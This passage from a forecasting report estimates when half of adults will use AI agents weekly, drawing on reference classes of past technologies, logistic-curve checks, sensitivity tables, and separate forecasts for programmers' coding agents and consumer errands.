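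**Durable devices** have the best data of any class. Kohli and colleagues list 15 products launched after 1945, and peak sales can stand in for mass adoption. The calculation leaves out two small successes, the electric knife and the trash compactor. Four of the other 13 had not peaked when the data ended, but the hazard method can include them as censored cases. A quarter of the products peak within 12 years, half within 14 and three-quarters within 23. Counting from 2025, those points would fall in 2037, 2039 and 2048 for agents.

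**Services on devices that people already own** spread much faster, but only two cases are well measured. Assistants on phones took six to nine years to reach half of adults. Generative AI took two to three and a half years, depending on the survey. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 52% of adults used a language model every week in early 2025, and 65% in May 2026. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found only 50% in March 2026. With so few cases, the spread of the forecast is a judgement. It gives AI agents a quarter chance of reaching half of adults within four years (by the beginning of 2029), an even chance within six (2031) and a three-quarters chance within nine (2034).

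The last class is **products that spread but saw only shallow use**, such as voice assistants, smart speakers, handheld computers and video calling. The last two took about 30 years or more to reach most people. If AI agents follow this class, their chance of reaching half of adults is perhaps 4% by 2034, 10% by 2040 and 25% by 2050. This class is also a proxy for outright failure, which the other two classes leave out.

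### The combined forecast

The services class gets the most weight, 60%, because agents need no new hardware and OpenAI has put them inside an app that over a billion people open every week. The shallow class gets 30%, because the event requires people to hand over whole tasks and most people have not started doing that. Durable devices get 10%, in case shops, banks and websites take as long to adapt to agents as earlier industries took to build networks and content.

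| By the end of | Durable devices (10%) | Services on owned devices (60%) | Shallow products (30%) | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| 2030 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| 2034 | 15% | 80% | 4% | 51% |
| 2040 | 53% | 95% | 10% | 65% |
| 2050 | 81% | 100% | 25% | 76% |

The combined chance passes 50% in late 2034. Averaging the dates would mean little, because the classes describe three different futures and in one of them mass adoption may never happen.

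### Does current growth agree?

A separate check uses only the present level and growth of use. In a logistic curve, the share of people x grows at the yearly rate gx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate while the share is still small. The time needed to reach half of the population is

t = (1/g) × ln[0.5(K − x) / (x(K − 0.5))]

In June 2026, 8% of adults surveyed by Channel V Media said they used agentic AI. If adoption follows a logistic curve from that share with a ceiling of 100%, it will reach 50% in ln(11.5)/g, or about 2.44/g, where g is the logistic growth rate.

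Earlier products provide rough estimates of g. Smartphone adoption rose from 10% to 53% of Americans in four years, which implies 0.58. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), chatbot use rose from 33% to 49% of adults in two years, which implies 0.33. Edelman's figure for near-daily AI use rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, which implies about 2.4. That increase looks too large to rely on, because a Pew Research Center (2026) report published between those dates found that about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily.

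The table gives the years until half of adults use agents every week.

| Share now | Ceiling | g = 0.33 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 7.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 8% | 70% | 9.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 8% | 55% | 12.3 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 100% | 10.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The last row has the more realistic starting point, 3%, because an estimated 2.8% of American adults used OpenAI's agents weekly in September 2026. From there, agents would reach half of adults in mid-2032 if they grew at the smartphone's pace, and in 2029 if they grew at twice that pace. Both dates fall within the range for services that run on devices people already own.

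However, this method has a poor record when applied early. Smart speakers rose from 7% to 18% in a year, so g was 1.07. A curve fitted to those two points reaches half of Americans in 2019, but smart speakers are still at 39%. Smartphones rose from 10% to 14% in the first year of their series, and the same method puts them at half in late 2014, two years after they actually got there. One year of growth gives no information about the ceiling, and if the ceiling is below 50%, adoption will never reach half, however fast it grows.

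The ceiling can also move. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models one that rises as related technologies develop. The ceiling for agents would rise if more shops accepted them or banks settled who pays for mistakes. The model also produces booms and busts when investment runs too high. It is theoretical and gives no dates, but a bust that ended free access to agents would slow the growth that forecasters were extrapolating.

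### What moves the date

| Change to the forecast | Chance by end of 2030 | Even odds reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Late 2034 |
| Clock starts with AutoGPT, March 2023 | 40% | Early 2033 |
| Clock starts with ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | 19% | Mid-2036 |
| Shallow class 15%, services 75% | 38% | Late 2032 |
| Shallow class 50%, services 40% | 20% | 2041 |

Choosing a different first product moves the date by at most two years in either direction. The plausible start dates for agents all fall within four years, unlike those for the mouse. Raising the chance that agents stay shallow from 30% to 50% moves the date by about seven years.

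The forecast depends more on how adoption is defined than on the timing assumptions. If SEON's 68% is right by its own definition, mass adoption has already happened. A July 2026 survey by Epoch AI, which used a looser but more careful measure, found that one in five workers delegated work to AI. That is about 12% of all adults, and starting the logistic curve there instead of at 8% brings the date forward by less than a year at g = 0.6.

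The forecast also depends on how often someone must use agents to count as an adopter. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* found that 64% of Americans used AI tools at least once a month, 50% at least once a week and 26% at least once a day. If agents show the same pattern and grow at the smartphone's pace, counting monthly rather than weekly users would bring the forecast date forward by about a year, and counting only daily users would delay it by nearly two.

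### Coding

Half of professional programmers in the United States will probably be using a coding agent every week in 2027, if they aren't already. The present share is an estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish totals only for their own products. If a third of the 35 million people who used OpenAI's agents in September were programmers, its products alone reached between a quarter and two-fifths of the world's 30 to 50 million programmers. If the US share starts at 30% and follows a logistic curve, it will reach half in about eight months at g = 1.2 a year, or 17 months at g = 0.6. The chance that it reaches half by the end of 2028 is around 85%. The other 15% allows for the starting share being wrong, or for many new users trying an agent once or twice and stopping.

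This forecast doesn't require agents to improve much. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a June 2026 update from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. But programmers already benefit from delegating code at much lower success rates.

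Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year. This figure deserves little weight in a forecast of adoption because it measures how heavily a small group uses agents when nearly all of its members already do, so it can't show how many other programmers will start.

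### Consumer errands

The errands forecast is the chance that half of adults let an agent complete a booking, purchase or similar chore every week. That chance is about 9% by the end of 2030 and 24% by the end of 2034, and it reaches 50% only around 2050. These figures use the same three classes, weighted 60% to shallow products, 30% to services and 10% to devices. The count starts in July 2026 rather than earlier because Operator cost $200 a month and few households could have considered it.

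The main reason for the pessimistic weights is that AI influences far more purchases than it completes. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI influenced $262 billion of online holiday sales in 2025, about a fifth of the total. Agents completed only a tiny fraction of purchases. The largest figure behind the failed 5% prediction was about $1 billion in annual transactions, reported by the founder of a company called Instinct. That is less than 0.1% of what people spent online in that holiday season.

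Sellers and buyers are both holding back. In January 2026 most large American and European merchants had AI assistants on their sites, but even the more advanced ones generally stopped short of payment, according to the consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners (2026). YouGov found that consumers are wary of giving agents control over their spending, and Rijo reports that only 18% of those in Channel V Media's survey called agents a good idea. The 40% who would let an agent do an everyday task probably reflect current opinion rather than a lasting limit, because willingness usually grows as people see a product work. If 40% were the limit, agents that run errands would never reach half of adults.

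Agents placed about 1.6 of every million Uber orders in late October 2026, a tiny share even allowing for how quick a ride is to order by hand. If that share grew tenfold every year, it would reach 5% in four and a half years, and if it tripled every year, it would take more than nine.

### What should change the forecast

Sarma and colleagues advise people who plan around AI to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. For AI agents, the most useful observation is the share of adults who delegate a multi-step task to AI every week, measured at the end of 2027 by a survey that describes the behaviour without using the word "agent".

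If agents behave like services on owned devices, the share has perhaps a 60% chance of being above 20% by then and a 15% chance of being below 10%. For shallow products, the two chances are 15% and 60%, and for durable devices 5% and 70%. Multiplying each class's present weight by its chance of the result that occurs, then rescaling the weights to add up to 100%, gives the new forecast.

| Share at the end of 2027 | New weights: services, shallow, devices | Chance by end of 2030 | Even odds reached |
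|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 88%, 11%, 1% | 44% | Around the end of 2031 |
| 10% to 20% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 30% | Late 2034 |
| Below 10% | 26%, 53%, 21% | 13% | Late 2040s |

An existing monthly survey could include such a question. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the survey, which began in October 2026 with 2,015 adults, a large enough sample to distinguish 10% from 20%. Its questions differ slightly from those Epoch AI used in March and July, so comparisons with those earlier surveys are risky.

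Different signals would change the forecast for errands. If Visa or Mastercard introduced a rule on who pays for an agent's mistakes, or a state required businesses to accept cancellations from customers' agents, ten points of weight should move from shallow products to services. That would raise the chance for errands by the end of 2034 from 24% to 31%. The *State of AI Report* lists both events among its open predictions for 2027. A major retailer reporting that agents completed more than 5% of its online sales would be much stronger evidence. It would justify moving about 30 points of weight, which would raise the chance to 44%.

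New agents and higher test scores should change the forecast very little, because they are already expected and because voice assistants improved for years without taking over errands. A one-year fall in users would be only weak evidence of failure, since sales often drop after takeoff and then recover.
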